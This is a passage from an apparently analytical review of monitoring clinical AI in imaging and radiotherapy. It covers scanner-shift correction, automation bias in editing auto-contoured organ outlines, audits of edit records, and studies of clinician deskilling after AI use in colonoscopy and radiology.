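Another approach is to monitor the inputs, such as the brightness and noise of the images, the patients' ages, or the scanner model and software version recorded in each file. Those records revealed the cause of the jump in Scotland. Input monitoring can raise an alarm before the software has affected many decisions, but it can also flag many changes that do not affect performance. Zech and colleagues' second model could identify the hospital from almost any X-ray, so a sensitive enough detector would report a shift between nearly any two hospitals. Yet their pneumonia models trained on data from a single institution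 did not perform significantly worse in Indiana, although there were too few cases there to rule out a moderate loss.

An input change does no harm if the software does not depend on the feature that changed, or if scores shift without crossing the threshold. When performance does drop, the differences that a team finds in the inputs may not be the cause. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in young children. The model's performance dropped sharply when the team ran it on new patients without using its output in their care. The new patients were younger, more of them had the problem in the right kidney, and their images looked different. Adjusting the model for age and side improved its AUC only slightly.

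Software can also estimate the uncertainty of its output, for instance by measuring how much several versions of a model disagree about an image. A rise in average uncertainty may indicate images unlike those the model was trained on. But a model that has learned a shortcut can make errors without a rise in uncertainty.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tried to correct a shift rather than only detect it, using the scores alone. Their method replaces each score from a new scanner with the score that held the same rank on the old one. If 5% of women scored above 0.4 on the old scanner and 5% score above 0.6 on the new one, the method converts 0.6 to 0.4, so the old threshold works again. About 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough to make this correction.

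The team, which included Kheiron staff, calibrated a model on Hologic images and tested it on images from three other makes of machine. On all three, the AUC held up but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted, and the correction largely restored that balance. On the IMS Giotto machine, the correction raised sensitivity + specificity − 1 from 0.30 to 0.65. On the Siemens and GE machines it hardly changed this figure, because it reduced one kind of error but increased the other by about as much. The correction also worked in a simulated software upgrade that made the images sharper.

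This kind of correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot help where the software ranks cancers badly, as it seems to have done on the Philips machine. It also works only if the disease is about as common among the new scanner's patients as among the old one's. Suppose a hospital used it when moving the hypothetical software from screening to the clinic for women with symptoms, where 1,000 of 10,000 women have cancer. The correction would return the share of women flagged to the screening level of 5.5%, or 551 women. Even if all 551 had cancer, the software would miss the other 449 women with the disease.

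## Planted errors and editing records in radiotherapy contouring

Auto-contouring software doesn't warn users when it draws an organ badly, so the patient's main protection is the radiographer, dosimetrist or oncologist who edits the outline. To measure how well this editing works, researchers can plant known errors in the outlines and count how many the editors remove, or compare the outlines a department approved with the ones its software drew. Planted-error tests measure the share of errors caught directly, but they are rare. Editing records are easier to collect and can cover more than a thousand patients, but they show only how much editors changed, and editors may have good or bad reasons for changing less.

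### Errors planted in the outlines

In *OSAIRIS*, Constantinou, Hoole and Wong (2025) evaluated an open-source model of that name, which outlines organs at risk in the head and neck and in the male pelvis. They measured its accuracy and the time it saved, and tested whether clinicians would notice errors in its outlines. In an exercise they called "Mystery Shopping", they planted errors in outlines that clinicians then edited. The clinicians removed 72% of the errors in the head and neck cases and 81% in the prostate cases.

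These percentages are the catch rates in the missed-error formula. At these rates, for every 100 errors that editors correct, about 39 get through in the head and neck and about 23 in the pelvis.

The clinicians' edits showed anchoring bias, apparently more for some structures than for others. The overall rates could therefore combine organs in which clinicians correct nearly every error with organs in which they leave many uncorrected. A department would need the rate for each organ, because errors in some organs do far more harm than in others.

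Time may partly explain the lower rate in the head and neck. The model saved 30 minutes (67% of the contouring time) there and five minutes (36%) in prostate cases. This implies that clinicians spent about 15 minutes on a head and neck case and 10 on a prostate case. A head and neck case normally has many more organs, several of them tiny, so each one probably got less attention.

Constantinou and colleagues also had clinicians rate outlines without knowing who or what had drawn them, and the clinicians rated the gold-standard outlines no higher than the AI's. This is a good result for the software, but it also suggests that noticeably different outlines can look equally acceptable. Someone who can't tell such outlines apart by eye will struggle to spot a plausible error.

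The catch rate in any such test depends on how obvious the planted errors are, and editors may check more carefully during a formal evaluation than on a busy afternoon. However, the oncologist or physicist might later catch some of the errors that editors miss.

### Corrections that stop short

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) studied how editors deal with the software's own errors. Two oncologists, each with over ten years' experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand. Two months later they edited outlines that Limbus, a commercial product, had generated for the same patients. A panel of three specialists agreed on reference outlines. The table shows the average Dice overlap with that reference in 25 patients.

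| Structure and oncologist | Software alone | Drawn by hand | Software outline after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, first | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Prostate, second | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum, first | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Rectum, second | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder, first | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Bladder, second | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Both oncologists outlined the prostate less accurately when they edited the software's outline than when they drew their own. Their edits closed about two-thirds of the gap between the software's score and the score for their own drawings. For the bladder, which the software outlined well, editing worked at least as well as drawing a new outline.

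The two oncologists nevertheless agreed with each other much better after editing. The overlap between their prostate outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89, so the edited outlines resembled each other more than either resembled the reference. Strolin's team in Bologna counted such agreement as a benefit of auto-contouring, but here it came with a loss of accuracy, as anchoring would predict. However, the panel seems to have drawn its reference from scratch, which may have favoured the hand-drawn outlines.

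The effect on dose is harder to interpret. For nine patients per oncologist, Arjmandi and colleagues made a treatment plan on the reference outlines, then calculated the dose the same plan gave to the other outlines. The edited outlines were too small in the middle of the prostate, where the hand-drawn ones were too large, so more of the edited volume lay in the high-dose region. Coverage looked better partly because the edited outlines left out some of the prostate.

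When the researchers made new plans for each set of outlines, all the plans met the hospital's dose criteria. But they seem to have scored each plan against the outlines used to make it. A plan can pass that test while underdosing tissue that the outline omits.

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues similarly found that, for bladder cancer patients in Essen, the accuracy of physician-supervised outlines depended strongly on the accuracy of the initial AI outlines. They concluded that automation bias reduced precision for complex target volumes. The time pressure of online adaptive treatment probably makes physicians less inclined to redraw a poor outline.

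A starting outline can influence the person editing it even when a human drew it. In an earlier randomised experiment, eight experts edited outlines of organs near brain tumours, drawn by software, their colleagues or themselves. Editing reduced the differences between the experts whatever the source.

People may also accept an outline after hardly looking at it. In a 2017 experiment in Toulouse, five physicians outlined brain tumours in three patients. They could draw on every slice, or draw on some and have software fill in the slices between. The researchers logged every action. The physicians corrected 48% of the filled-in outlines and 47% of the hand-drawn ones, so they seemed equally critical of both. But although they returned to every slice they had drawn by hand, they never returned to 20 of the 136 filled-in outlines (15%), which they had viewed for an average of 0.6 seconds. One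 physician accounted for 13 of those 20.

Outlines that began with the tool were more alike by an average of 0.2 to 0.5 mm, far less than the 3 to 5 mm that guidelines add around such tumours to allow for uncertainties in treatment delivery. However, the tool only interpolated between outlines that the physicians had drawn themselves, and the physicians chose when to use it, perhaps on the easier slices. The researchers also excluded slices near the ends of the tumour, where the physicians disagreed most. Software that draws a whole organ could have a much stronger influence.

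### The first patients after an introduction

Records from routine work can show whether staff behave this way outside experiments. In *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023) studied the first 30 patients whose pelvic organs their hospital outlined with an in-house model, using images from an MRI-guided treatment machine. To check the results, three expert planners outlined from scratch ten cases from before the model was introduced and ten from after, without knowing which were which.

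| Organ | Slices left unmodified | Dice overlap with experts, before | Dice overlap with experts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right femoral head | 96.2% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Left femoral head | 95.4% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Bladder | 59.5% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rectum | 68.2% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The clearest sign that planners relied on the software comes from the rectum. In a test on 20 earlier patients, the model's rectum outlines had a median Dice of 0.87. If planners had edited the model's outlines to match what they would have drawn, the overlap between the model's outlines and the final ones should have stayed near 0.87. It was 0.98, so planners had accepted most of the differences between the model's outlines and what they would have drawn.

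This seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. Planners working by hand had reached only 0.88 agreement with the experts' rectum outlines, so many of the differences they stopped correcting may have been ordinary variation between people. The fall to 0.85 was not statistically significant. For the femoral heads, the final outlines varied less than before, and the improvement on the left side was significant. An experienced planner who reviewed the final outlines found errors of low potential importance in four slices from two patients, and no errors of greater importance.

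Abdulkadir and colleagues also compared maximum doses in the experts' outlines with those in the outlines used for treatment. For the rectum, the mean difference was 0.1 Gy before the introduction and −0.9 Gy after it. For the bladder, it was −0.9 Gy before and zero after. Neither change was significant, but with ten cases in each group and rectal differences that varied by about 2.5 Gy from patient to patient, the study could easily have missed a real change of 2 or 3 Gy. The maximum dose also depends on one small spot, usually beside the target, so it is a poor measure of errors elsewhere in the organ.

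The researchers concluded that automation bias had occurred but had done little harm to planning. That conclusion is reasonable for 30 patients at the hospital whose scans were used to train the model. The results give little indication of what planners would do if the model began to fail.

### Eighteen months of edits in London

Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025) describe a longer record from a large London department in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*. Their script compared outlines from MVision software with the ones staff finally approved for 1,255 patients over 18 months, in nine two-month periods. About 40 people edited the outlines. The script calculated surface Dice with a 3 mm tolerance and counted the outlines staff had left unchanged.

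During the audit, the department and the manufacturer made changes to three structures. Those changes would have contributed to the apparent sharp fall in editing even if staff had checked exactly as before.

- The department altered its own practice for the femoral heads after two months, to include the neck of the bone as the software did.
- After about four months it configured the software to enlarge the spinal cord by 1 mm, because staff had found the outline too tight.
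- After about six months the manufacturer updated the outline of the heart with the upper part of the pulmonary artery, which had stopped too low.

| | First period | Later periods |
|---|---|---|
| All organs: mean surface Dice | 0.87 | 0.97 by the end |
| All organs: outlines left unedited | 21.5% | 40% by the end |
| Without the three changed structures: mean surface Dice | Similar throughout | Similar throughout |
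| Without the three changed structures: outlines left unedited | 24.5% | 40–47% |

The three changes therefore account for the rise in average surface Dice, but not for the growing share of unedited outlines. Surface Dice is unaffected by movements of less than 3 mm, whereas even the smallest change means an outline no longer counts as unedited. Since surface Dice otherwise stayed flat while the share of unedited outlines rose, staff seem mainly to have stopped making small edits.

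The drop came after the first two months, and the level then stayed roughly steady. If trust had grown slowly over a year of good results, the drop would have been more gradual. A change in the patients can't explain the initial drop either, though it may have affected later periods. From the fourth period, the department used other software for simple prostate cases, and these patients left the audit. Staff nearly always edited the bladder and rectum outlines, so having fewer of them in the records could raise the overall share of unedited outlines.

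Editing also differed greatly between organs. Over the whole audit, staff left 83% of spinal canals and 69% of kidneys untouched, but only 15% of bladders and 10% of rectums. The edits to those last two organs were small, with an average surface Dice of 0.98 for bladders and 0.96 for rectums. Both organs often lie right beside the target in pelvic treatment, so it is reassuring that staff kept editing them.

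The script also identified unusual cases, including a patient with transplanted kidneys, one with a 2.5 cm³ bladder, and a brain patient for whom someone had run the wrong model. In one two-month period, the software drew only the lower part of the oesophagus in five of 11 patients, and the department reported the fault to the manufacturer. Mason and colleagues say that in every unusual case, either staff had corrected the outline or the problem had no clinical effect.

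That result is less reassuring than it sounds because the script, like any correction log, misses errors that nobody corrects. A contour covering only half the oesophagus would have scored a perfect 1 if nobody had noticed the error.

Staff told Mason and colleagues that they edited less because the software followed guidelines closely, which had made local practice more uniform, and because they had stopped making edits that would not affect the plan. Mason and colleagues thought the change was probably a mixture of automation bias and conscious decisions. They singled out the outline of the large airways near the lungs as one where reduced editing might reflect bias, but they had only 27 examples of it. They did not analyse individual staff or recalculate doses.

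### Editors who differ from their colleagues

An average over 40 people could hide one person who had stopped checking. Mason and colleagues report that in a 2024 audit by Nealon and colleagues, staff edited the outlines of head and neck organs less over time, and one dosimetrist edited differently from the others. Nealon's team suggested that automation bias affected individual dosimetrists. Mason and colleagues think they may have seen less of this in London because their software's outlines needed only minor editing.

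In *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring*, Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues (2020) examined a year of edits to software-drawn head and neck outlines in Groningen, covering 103 patients. Some of the researchers worked for Mirada, which made the software. For every point on each approved outline, they calculated the distance to the software's outline. The median was under 2 mm for all organs, and most edits made the outline larger. Three radiation therapy technologists (RTTs), who do much the same work as therapeutic radiographers in Britain, edited 95 of the cases. One made a slightly wider range of changes than the other two, but the patients differed too, so this may mean little.

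Brouwer and colleagues also found edits that moved outlines away from the guideline. Staff often extended the muscles at the back of the throat further forward than the guideline allowed, though the software had been trained on outlines that followed it. Some mistakenly included the lips in the outline of the cheek lining. Less editing would have made these outlines more accurate. For the spinal cord, more than a third of the surface points moved by at least 10 mm, mostly because staff extended the outline down the scan to a level that varied with the patient's treatment.

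The largest edits were near large tumours and severe dental artefacts, where editing is desirable. The department had also changed its couch and how it immobilised patients since collecting the training scans, and patients' necks now bent further back. Brouwer and colleagues thought this shift might have affected the amount of editing. Vaassen's audit of breast and lung patients similarly linked editing to changes in CT protocol.

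The most direct attempt to identify automation bias in individual staff is a pilot in Cyprus. Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, in *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, used the monitoring product AIQUALIS to compare software outlines with approved ones in more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. Four radiographers had edited the organ outlines. For 13 of 14 structures, they edited less in routine use than staff had during commissioning. For the brain, only one of the four made corrections similar to those at commissioning.

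The researchers showed the radiographers interim results in July 2024. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average surface Dice fell from 0.95 to 0.66, meaning that the radiographer's outlines differed from the software's over much more of their surface. Doolan and colleagues interpret the drop as reduced automation bias.

The change shows that feedback can alter behaviour quickly, but it is unclear whether the outlines improved. In the London audit, no organ had an average surface Dice below 0.87. A figure of 0.66 could mean that the software was performing badly on these patients and the radiographer had been accepting its poor outlines, or that the radiographer, having just heard that they edited too little, began to edit too much. Ten days may have included only a few patients, and the poster does not compare the outlines with an independent reference.

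Two of the poster's six authors, Djamal Boukerroui and Mark Gooding, work for the company Inpictura, and both also co-wrote the Groningen audit. The poster is partly a demonstration of the product and gives its web address. It appears on the website of a company that sells dosimetry equipment.

In a comparison of radiographers' edits in the congress abstracts of ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, very heavy and very light editing were both associated with lower ratings of clinical acceptability from colleagues. If this holds more widely, a department can't treat more editing as safer, and would have to look at anyone who edits much more or much less than the rest.

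Experienced doctors may edit less because they recognise which outlines need no correction. In a reader study by the developers of a model for cervical cancer, *BAT-RM* (2026), junior doctors edited an average of 1.7 slices per case, senior doctors 0.9 and experts 0.4, and the experts' final outlines were the most accurate. However, the experts reportedly raised the overlap with the reference, measured as the shared volume divided by the combined volume, from 0.947 for the model alone to 0.986, which is hard to reconcile with changing less than one slice per patient on average.

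### Why people edit less

Standardisation explains part of the fall in editing. When the London department adopted the software's definition of the femoral head, edits disappeared without anyone checking less. In Groningen, staff would have come closer to the guideline for the throat muscles by accepting the software's outline. Even the best editors may add little when a model has learned a department's rules well. *Validation of clinical acceptability of deep-learning-based automated segmentation of organs-at-risk* (Lucido, DeWees and colleagues, 2023) reports a blinded randomised experiment that compared outlines of 42 head and neck organs in 20 patients with a gold standard. The unrevised AI outlines had an average Dice above 0.8 for 34 organs, compared with 32 after oncologists revised them and 20 when an assistant drew the outlines by hand and an oncologist revised them.

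The two experts who produced the gold standard had also produced the model's training outlines, spending over 11 hours on each patient. A hospital that buys a product trained elsewhere can't expect the model's outlines to match its own rules as closely. The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) warns that models can spread one institution's departures from guidelines to others. Staff at a hospital using such a model would draw more uniform outlines, with errors in the same places.

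Greater uniformity is easy to demonstrate, which is one reason so many studies report it. Balagopal (2026), in *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring*, cites a five-centre trial with 500 patients and 37 physicians, in which AI assistance improved geometric agreement and saved much time. Balagopal also cites a systematic review in which auto-contouring generally made observers more consistent, by an amount that varied between structures. But some studies of consistency have no standard of accuracy. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* lists one such study, with 20 prostate patients, two oncologists and an earlier version of the Limbus product. The researchers analysed agreement without a reference outline, so their study could have missed the kind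 of effect Arjmandi found.

Staff may also sensibly skip edits that would not change the dose, as the Royal College of Radiologists recommends. In London, staff told the auditors that they had stopped adjusting the outline of the spinal canal far from the target, and they edited the outlines of the nerves to the arm less once the department began outlining them for treatments with looser limits. Brouwer and colleagues suggested training staff to accept outlines that differ from the ideal by less than a set threshold.

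Leaving some errors uncorrected is sensible only if editors can judge which errors matter before a plan exists. At that stage they know roughly where the tumour is, but not how the beams will approach it. They have even less information in departments where radiographers edit the organ outlines before a doctor outlines the target. *Theme Correction*, a project page on dose-aware contouring, describes an experiment in which experts judged whether changes to an outline would make the dose worse. They called 46% of the changes that made no difference "worse", and they agreed with each other only weakly to moderately.

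These experts leaned towards caution, so new users of auto-contouring may well make many unnecessary edits at first and then stop making them. That would produce the early fall in edits seen in London. The experts' poor judgement is also a reason to doubt editors who say the edits they skipped were harmless.

Automation bias remains the best explanation for some of the results. In Arjmandi's experiment, the same oncologists drew the prostate more accurately themselves than they left it when editing. Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the oncologists may have consciously judged the outlines good enough, which would be reasonable if the remaining errors were harmless. But the structure on which both oncologists did worse was the prostate, the treatment target, where accuracy matters most. The quick reaction to feedback in Cyprus is weaker evidence of bias, because people who learn that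 someone is measuring their edits may make more of them whether they are needed or not.

The London results look more like standardisation and staff sensibly skipping minor edits than a general decline in checking. Most of the change came early and involved small edits, and staff still regularly corrected the bladder and rectum contours. However, an early loss of attention could have produced some of the same pattern, and the audit could not count the errors that staff accepted.

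### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about measurements that departments could make.

| Measurement over time | Automation bias | Standardisation | Sensible neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | Falls, even beside the target | Stays the same | Falls only where the dose would not change |
| Places where edits stop | Anywhere | Where staff used to depart from the protocol | Far from the target |
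| Outlines the same staff draw from scratch | Differ from those they accept | Move closer to the protocol | Differ from those they accept only where it doesn't matter |
| Dose to an independently drawn outline | Sometimes above the limit | Within the limit | Within the limit |

For the last measurement, a department would keep the plan made on the accepted outline and calculate the dose to a second outline, drawn by someone who had not seen the first. Making a new plan for the second outline would hide any dose error caused by the first. Abdulkadir and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but with too few patients to detect rare failures.

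Choo (2024) developed a method that could show where missing edits matter. It enlarges an organ's outline step by step and checks whether the dose to the enlarged organ would exceed a limit, which identifies the parts where an inaccurate outline could be dangerous. If people keep editing those parts but stop editing the rest, their choice is sensible.

Software logs could show whether someone looked at an outline before accepting it, as in Toulouse. They could distinguish a person who scrolls through every slice of a kidney and decides to change nothing from one who never opens most of the slices. Arjmandi and colleagues propose interviews after contouring for a similar purpose, though people may not know that a starting outline has influenced them. All these records would need to identify the editor, the software version and the scanning protocol, so that nobody mistakes one person's habits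 or a model update for a change across the whole department.

Planted errors would still be the most direct test, provided the department repeats the test with errors of similar size in the same organs. About 40 errors in each of two rounds would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would require nearly 300 in each round.

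## Evidence on loss of skill

Staff need to be able to outline organs without the software, because when it fails someone has to notice and do the work by hand. Editing records show how much staff change the software's outlines, but not whether they could still draw them unaided. There is little evidence on whether AI weakens such skills, and the best-known measurement comes from endoscopy, not radiology or radiotherapy.

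### Three claims that need different studies

"Deskilling" can mean that experienced staff lose a skill they once had, or that trainees never acquire it, which Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls "never-skilling". It can also mean that staff keep the skill but use it less when AI is available, as in automation bias.

| Claim | Study needed | Result that would support the claim |
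|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff lose a skill | Test staff without AI before they start using it and again after a long period of use, alongside similar staff who never use it | AI users fall behind and stay behind for some time after the AI is withdrawn |
| Trainees never acquire a skill | Randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, then test them all without it | The AI-trained group does worse |
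| Staff perform worse only while the tool is present | Test the same staff before the AI arrives, while they use it, and after it is withdrawn | Performance falls while the AI is in use and soon recovers |

Without a comparison group, researchers could mistake other changes for an effect of AI. Patients, equipment and workload all change over a year, and trainees improve with practice whatever tools they use. A single test straight after the AI is withdrawn isn't enough to show a loss of skill, since a person who does badly may just be in the habit of waiting for the AI's mark.

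To test how using AI affects learning, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task, and half of them used an AI assistant, according to Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest*. In a quiz afterwards, the AI users scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI users had particular trouble with questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which people checking AI output also have to do. The quiz measured only what people learned from one task, so it cannot show whether a year of working with AI would make them worse programmers.

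### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the live video. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

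Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days without AI. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

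On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A trial comparing only the days with and without AI would have suggested that the software raised detection by 2.9 percentage points, although the doctors had found adenomas at least as often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

The study had no comparison group, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, counting those done with and without AI, rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this heavier workload could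 have lowered detection. But these figures exclude screening examinations, so some of the extra work may have replaced the suspended screening, and the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

A change in the mix of patients is a harder explanation to dismiss. Patients who came off the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients in the main comparison had been referred.

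The size of the fall also varied greatly. Detection rates fell by 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres where they had been highest (39.7% and 29.4%). The counts in the paper imply falls of only about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. If the women had kept their original rate, they would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients, roughly two-thirds of the total shortfall.

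Budzyń and colleagues point out that regression to the mean could explain the large falls at the best centres, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This would not by itself explain the fall in the overall average, unless the centres' results, taken together, happened to be unusually high in the three months before AI was introduced.

The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, though there were too few advanced ones to be sure. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were searching less.

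Osmani doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and asked whether they had changed their habits instead. A change of habit seems more plausible. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth might search less actively when the software is off, and might recover quickly if the centre removed it altogether.

### Norwegian and Japanese results

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after endoscopists stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is a growth on the bowel lining, which may or may not be an adenoma.

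| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate, so there was no clear sign that the doctors had lost skill or learned from the software.

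Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary, because when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

The Norwegian results do not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points. The measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to those polyps. The less experienced doctors had gained practice by the start of the last phase, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

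A Japanese study, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), followed 53 endoscopists for three years at a centre that had installed AI in only half its examination rooms. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. These results fit less well with the idea that doctors do worse whenever they use AI part of the time. But the study was not randomised, and ordinary learning over three years could have offset a loss of skill.

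### How far this applies to radiology and radiotherapy

Sánchez's review included studies from any specialty that measured how clinicians performed without AI after they had used it. He searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence only in the Polish study. However, he selected sources by judgement rather than trying to include everything, and the review omits the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it is weak evidence that nobody has measured skill loss in radiology.

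To measure loss of skill in contouring, a department would have to ask staff to outline scans from scratch before the software is introduced and again after a year or more of use. It could do the same for treatment planning, or for plan checking, where physicists would review plans with known errors without an automated checking tool. Until someone does this, claims about skill loss in these tasks rest mostly on inference from other work.

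Colonoscopy is an imperfect guide to radiology and radiotherapy, so the six-point fall in Poland is not an estimate of what would happen in either. In colonoscopy, the doctor has to steer the camera and look behind folds, and the software can mark only what the camera shows. If the doctor searches less thoroughly, some of the bowel may never appear on the screen. A radiologist, by contrast, has the whole mammogram available. A dosimetrist who edits outlines still looks at anatomy every day, and so might become slower at drawing but still be able to recognise a kidney.

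In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) measured how radiology residents' readings changed with AI assistance, rather than loss of skill. Ten residents read 112 mammography examinations without AI, then read them again four weeks later with the AI's output and their own earlier answers. Among breasts that two experts considered suspicious enough for BI-RADS category 4 or 5, the share that residents also put in those categories rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

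The residents did better with AI help, but nobody tested them afterwards without it, so the experiment can't show whether they had learned anything. It also had no group that reread the images without AI, and a second look alone might have improved the answers.

### Interviews and surveys

Researchers at King's College London interviewed 32 oncologists, radiographers, dosimetrists and clinical scientists at five English radiotherapy centres. According to HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool* (2026), the interviewees were overwhelmingly positive about auto-contouring, though they said it could make basic mistakes. They felt it had removed the most routine part of their job and left them the expert part. One oncologist said, "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps."

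*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through overreliance on AI.

Neither the American physicians' fear nor the English staff's confidence shows whether anyone's skills have changed. A physician can worry about a loss that has not happened, perhaps after reading about the Polish study. Staff may also have lost a skill without noticing, because they never have to work without the software.

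*Auto-Contouring in Residency* (Thompson, 2025) reports a survey at one American institution, where residents believed that auto-contouring had improved their understanding of anatomy. Their teachers had seen wrong outlines and were unsure whether the residents had noticed the mistakes. They also thought residents were missing out on the repetition that helps people learn anatomy on CT. Both groups still thought the software was good for residents' education overall. The survey did not test how well residents outlined organs unaided, which could have shown which group was right about the residents' knowledge of anatomy.

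Thompson, a radiation oncology resident in Florida, describes the same uncertainty. Some training programmes let residents use auto-contouring freely, some ban it, and some make residents in their first year of the specialty draw organs by hand. Thompson drew the organs by hand for the first few patients with each new type of cancer, then compared the results with the software's. Thompson thought this worked well, but still wondered about having become too reliant on the tools. Thompson's department also has an MRI-guided treatment machine without auto-contouring, so its residents must be able to draw every organ by hand.

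### AI as a teacher

AI might also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to endoscopists trained conventionally. Those trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when they worked independently. This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so one or two talented people could have produced the difference.

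A trainee who always sees the software's answer first may learn to agree with it. Wu suggests that trainees read the image themselves before comparing their reasoning with the AI's. This order may do little to stop experienced readers from following wrong advice, but it gives trainees practice and shows them where they and the software disagree. Wu also proposes using AI to find patterns in a trainee's mistakes across thousands of cases, which no supervisor has time to do.

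In contouring, the comparison could teach a trainee to follow guidelines more closely than the Groningen staff did with the throat muscles. But a trainee can't yet tell whether a contour reflects a guideline or a quirk of the software. If the software regularly ends the oesophagus too early, the trainee may come to think that it ends there, so someone who knows the anatomy has to go through the differences with them.

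### Skills a checker still needs

Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Few doctors today could examine a heart the way their predecessors did before the stethoscope, and patients are no worse off. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, replied that AI is different because its performance can drift, so it needs long-term human supervision.

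Ahmad's argument is stronger for some skills than for others. An experienced dosimetrist could probably do without the ability to draw a lung quickly on every slice, but still needs to know where the spinal cord outline should end and whether the local protocol counts the pulmonary artery as part of the heart. A radiologist needs to be able to search an unmarked mammogram for a faint cancer. The Nottingham readers could do this, yet they found far fewer of the missed cancers when they had the AI, so keeping a skill does not guarantee using it.

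An automatic treatment plan can meet every dose limit and still give the heart more radiation than necessary. Planners recognise this partly because they have tried to improve similar plans themselves. A physicist who checks the dose needs to understand the calculation well enough to question a result that looks odd near a metal implant.

Trainees may also need to practise tasks that experts can safely give up. The oncologist who saw no expertise in drawing around lumps and bumps had presumably done it many times. If people learn to recognise anatomy by drawing it, a trainee who skips this practice may never become able to check the software.

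Departments also need staff who can take over when the software is unavailable. The English staff said that outlining organs by hand took half an hour to two hours per patient, while the software produced a draft in five to ten minutes. If the software failed on a day when ten patients needed outlines, doing them by hand would take five to 20 hours of staff time. A department that had given that time to other work might not be able to cope, even if its staff had lost no skill.

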